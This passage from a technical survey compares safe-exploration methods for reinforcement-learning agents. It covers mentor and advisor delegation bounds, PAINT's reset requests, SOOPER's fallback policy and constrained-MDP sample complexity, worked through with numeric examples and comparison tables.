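For a run of T steps in a state space with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). With one dimension and T = 10,000, ε is 0.01 and the agent asks roughly 1,000 random questions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it then acts on a wrong prediction about 10 times. The mentor took each of those actions in a state within 0.01 of the current one, so with L = 1 each action adds at most 0.01 to the risk of a catastrophe. The total added risk is about 0.1. A catastrophe can lose at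 most the whole run's reward of 10,000, so the expected loss is about 1,000.

In general, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is T^(3/4) in one dimension. The table shows this rate without constants or logarithms, and gives it as a share of all steps in brackets.

| Dimensions | T = 10,000 | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 (10%) | 1 million (1%) |
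| 2 | 2,150 (22%) | 4.6 million (4.6%) |
| 10 | 6,580 (66%) | 43 million (43%) |

The shares shrink towards zero, so the agent eventually performs about as well as the mentor and rarely asks for help. With ten dimensions, this takes a very long time. The missing factors also matter. If every other quantity in the regret bound is 1, the logarithmic term multiplies the bound by about 10 at T = 10,000, which makes it larger than the total reward available and therefore useless as a guarantee. At 100 million steps, the bound is about a fifth of the total reward.

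The definition of regret is stricter than PAC-MDP in one respect. Plaut and colleagues run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state, so an agent that goes to "Hell" while the mentor goes to "Heaven" loses reward at every later step. But regret compares the agent only with the mentor. If the mentor stays on the island in world A, an agent that also stays has no regret, although it earns 0.2 per step and could earn 1 on the far side. The bound also allows total regret to keep growing, so unlike Safe-PAC-MDP, it doesn't limit the number of poor steps.

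Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Part of it takes a lot of computation, and it needs perfect distance measurements, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building such a detector is still a major open problem.

### Learning more than the advisor knows

Kosoy had earlier proved a regret bound for an agent that can hand over individual actions to an advisor. The advisor can be much worse than the agent eventually becomes, but it must never take an action that destroys long-term value and must have at least a small probability of taking a long-term optimal action. Kosoy calls such an advisor "sane". Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) dropped the requirement, in an earlier version of the theory, that the advisor favour the optimal action over all others.

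The agent starts with a finite list of candidate environments, each with a description of how the advisor would behave there. It picks a candidate at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that candidate. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every candidate it has not yet ruled out. If not, it lets the advisor act.

Suppose an advisor on the island jumps 10 per cent of the time in world A and never jumps in world B. A single jump rules out world B, and the agent can then jump whenever it likes. If the advisor declines 50 times in a row, world A becomes very unlikely, since a run that long would occur in world A only about 0.5 per cent of the time. The agent learns that the exit is safe by seeing the advisor choose to jump, without having to see what happens after a missed jump.

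This agent approaches the reward of the best policy, not just that of the advisor. If it looks about 10,000 steps ahead (1/(1 − γ) = 10,000), its regret is on the order of 1,000 and it hands over about 10 actions to the advisor, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can be large, because the bounds grow at least as fast as N^1.5 for N candidate environments. A list a hundred times as long therefore makes the bounds at least a thousand times larger. The guarantee also requires the true environment to be on the list, which is hard to ensure for a robot outdoors.

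### Carrying the agent home

A reset can help after a mistake, whereas advice has to come before it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that can ask a person to return them to the start. A robot arm might need this after knocking an object off a table, because it cannot pick the object up again. Their method, PAINT, learns to recognise such irreversible states and requests a reset when it estimates that the probability of being in one is above 50%, so nobody has to watch the robot constantly.

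To train the classifier, a person looks back over the robot's path at each reset and labels some of the states as reversible or irreversible. Every state before a reversible one is reversible, and every state after an irreversible one is irreversible, so the person can start in the middle of the path and keep halving the part that remains uncertain. A path of 100,000 steps needs only about 17 labels. PAINT then gives any action that leads to an irreversible state a lower value than every other action, so the robot learns to avoid those actions.

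PAINT needed 80 resets on a task that involved moving a mug around a table, and 124 on a peg insertion task, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. It needed about 750 for a simulated running robot that could fall on its back. Each of these three tasks took between about 1,000 and 8,700 labels. In a maze, PAINT needed about 3,300 labels, compared with 200,000 for safe learning methods that require one at every step.

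PAINT saves a lot of human effort, but it does not keep the agent out of irreversible states while it learns. After requesting a reset, the robot may even take some random actions before it is reset, to collect more examples of being stuck. A reset can rescue an agent stranded unharmed on the island, but not one that has broken in the pit.

Anyone who claims near-optimal behaviour that relies on resets should also state how many resets the agent may use. Xie and colleagues do not prove a limit on that number. They bound the reward lost through classifier errors, but the bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it allows a classifier error of 0.001 to cause a loss of up to about 20 out of a maximum value of 100.

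Later work has not removed the need for resets. Every method that had to work without resets failed on the traps in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* lists learning without resets as an open problem.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a policy that is safe but not very good. The designer might obtain one from a simulator or from old data. Each action has a cost, and the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs discounted, must stay within a budget d. The agent follows its own, more ambitious policy as long as

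cost so far + γ^t × (estimated cost of the next action, then the cautious policy) < d

at step t. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about where actions lead, so the agent hands over earlier in unfamiliar places.

For example, suppose the budget is 10, γ is 0.9 and the agent has used 4 by step 10, when a future cost counts for about 0.35 of its full amount. If taking the next action and then following the cautious policy has an estimated cost of 12, the total is about 8.2 and the agent goes ahead. If the estimate is 20, the total is about 11 and the cautious policy takes over. The check includes the cost of falling back after the action, so the agent does not find out too late that falling back would exceed the budget.

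The agent improves its own policy in a learned simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid handing over control when it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to explore.

With probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, and its regret against the best policy within that budget grows more slowly than the number of episodes N. The regret bound is roughly √N · Γ^(7/2), where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn. This bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which restricts the regret guarantee to environments with fairly smooth dynamics.

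SOOPER was also tested on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, it stayed within its cost limit and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. This is more convincing than simulation alone, but the practical version estimates uncertainty with a set of neural networks, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

A fallback policy does not have to provide a way back. On the island, staying put is a good cautious policy. SOOPER avoids being stuck there forever because each episode ends with a reset.

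Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty with a set of sampled models of the environment. The agent uses only policies that meet a tightened cost limit in every sample. The guarantee depends on at least one sample being close to the true environment. With four state variables, a prior error bound of 2 and δ = 0.05, their formula requires at least 8,900 samples, and with eight variables more than 26 million. They report that far fewer are enough in practice.

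Their method also needs at least one policy that is safe in every environment the designer considers possible. Vignola and colleagues remark that safety is "generally ill-posed" without such prior knowledge, because nothing would show that any policy is safe. A designer who cannot prove a return route must therefore know enough to justify the fallback.

### Limiting the average cost

SOOPER limits the expected cost of an episode instead of forbidding dangerous actions. The standard model for this is the constrained MDP, which adds a cost to each action. The agent must maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit b.

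Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes an agent needs to learn such a policy. The final policy's expected cost may exceed b by up to ε under the relaxed version of the limit, but not at all under the strict version. In both cases, its reward must be within ε of the best policy that respects the limit. In the table, H is the number of steps per episode, and ζ (zeta) is the gap between b and the expected cost of the safest policy. The last column uses seven states, three actions, H = 20, ε = 1 and ζ = 0.5, and omits constants and logarithms.

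| Limit | Episodes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | SAH³ / ε² | 168,000 |
| Strict | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) | 269 million |

The relaxed bound matches, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible bound for learning without a cost limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that a cost limit makes learning no harder if small violations are acceptable. The strict version is harder because the agent must aim below the limit to allow for errors in its estimates, and a small ζ leaves little room to do so.

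Both results are about the policy the algorithm returns at the end. During training, the agent may exceed the limit in many episodes. The "zero violation" of the strict version is also an average, because the final policy is a random mixture of all the policies used in training. A mixture that chooses with equal probability between a policy with an expected cost of 0 and one with an expected cost of 0.1 meets a limit of 0.05, even though half the time it runs the policy that exceeds the limit.

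Even a policy that meets the limit can cause a disaster. Suppose that falling into the pit in world B has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.05 per episode, and someone replaces the agent after each fall. A jump has a 20 per cent chance of ending in the pit, so the agent may jump in a quarter of all episodes. If it does, at least one fall in 20 episodes is more likely than not. The average cost is exactly what the designer allowed, but a designer with only one robot could not replace it after a fall.

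The relaxed version with ε = 1 gives no protection here, because the agent could exceed the limit by the full cost of a fall in every episode. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number of episodes in the example from 168,000 to 1.7 billion.

Lowering b far enough to rule out disasters does not work either. To keep the total risk over 10,000 episodes below 5 per cent, the designer would need a limit of about 0.000005 per episode. Costs cannot be negative, so ζ cannot exceed b, and the strict bound becomes about 2.7 quintillion episodes. At b = 0, which amounts to a ban, ζ is zero and the bound is infinite. Constrained MDPs work well for costs that add up, such as fuel or wear, but a single irreversible accident needs a separate rule.

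### Choosing among the options

| Option | What the designer must supply | What the agent's reward is close to | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the certified set | a starting safe set | the best policy within that set | missing much better rewards elsewhere |
| Mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | a competent mentor and a measure of similarity | the mentor's reward | bad advice, or a false similarity |
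| Sane advisor (Kosoy) | an advisor and a list of possible environments | the best policy's reward | an incomplete list |
| Resets (PAINT) | someone who can rescue the agent | no proven bound without an accurate classifier | damage that a reset cannot repair |
| Cautious policy (SOOPER) | a safe policy, a smooth environment and resets | the best policy within the cost budget | an accident that the budget allows |
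| Average-cost limit (Liu and colleagues) | known costs and repeated episodes | the best policy under the same limit | accidents during and after training |

The choice depends mainly on the worst that could happen beyond the exit. If the agent can only get stuck, resets are the simplest option, and the designer can estimate their cost from the number of call-outs. If the agent could suffer damage that is repairable at a known price, an average-cost limit is reasonable, and a cautious policy can keep those costs within budget during training as well.

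If one accident would end the project, the agent should ask someone who knows the exit or stay where it is. To keep such questions rare, an agent running ASE could practise whatever its analogies cover and ask a mentor only about exits for which it finds nothing to practise. The theorems above do not cover this combination, so the designer would need to prove that the mentor's answers are reliable enough to add those exits to the certified set.
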